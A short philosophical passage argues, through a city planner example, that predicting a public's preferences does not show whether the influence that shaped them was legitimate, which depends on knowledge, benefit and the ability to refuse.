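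Predicting a public's behavior by ascribing preferences to it wouldn't show whether the influence that shaped those preferences was objectionable. If the city's planner built bus lanes, many residents would probably come to prefer the bus after a few months of getting to work in 25 minutes. A planner that kept traffic bad and filled their phones with car advertisements might produce an equally stable preference for driving. Both publics would be easy to predict. To judge the planner's influence in each case, we would have to ask what the residents knew, whether the change was good for them, and whether they could have refused it.
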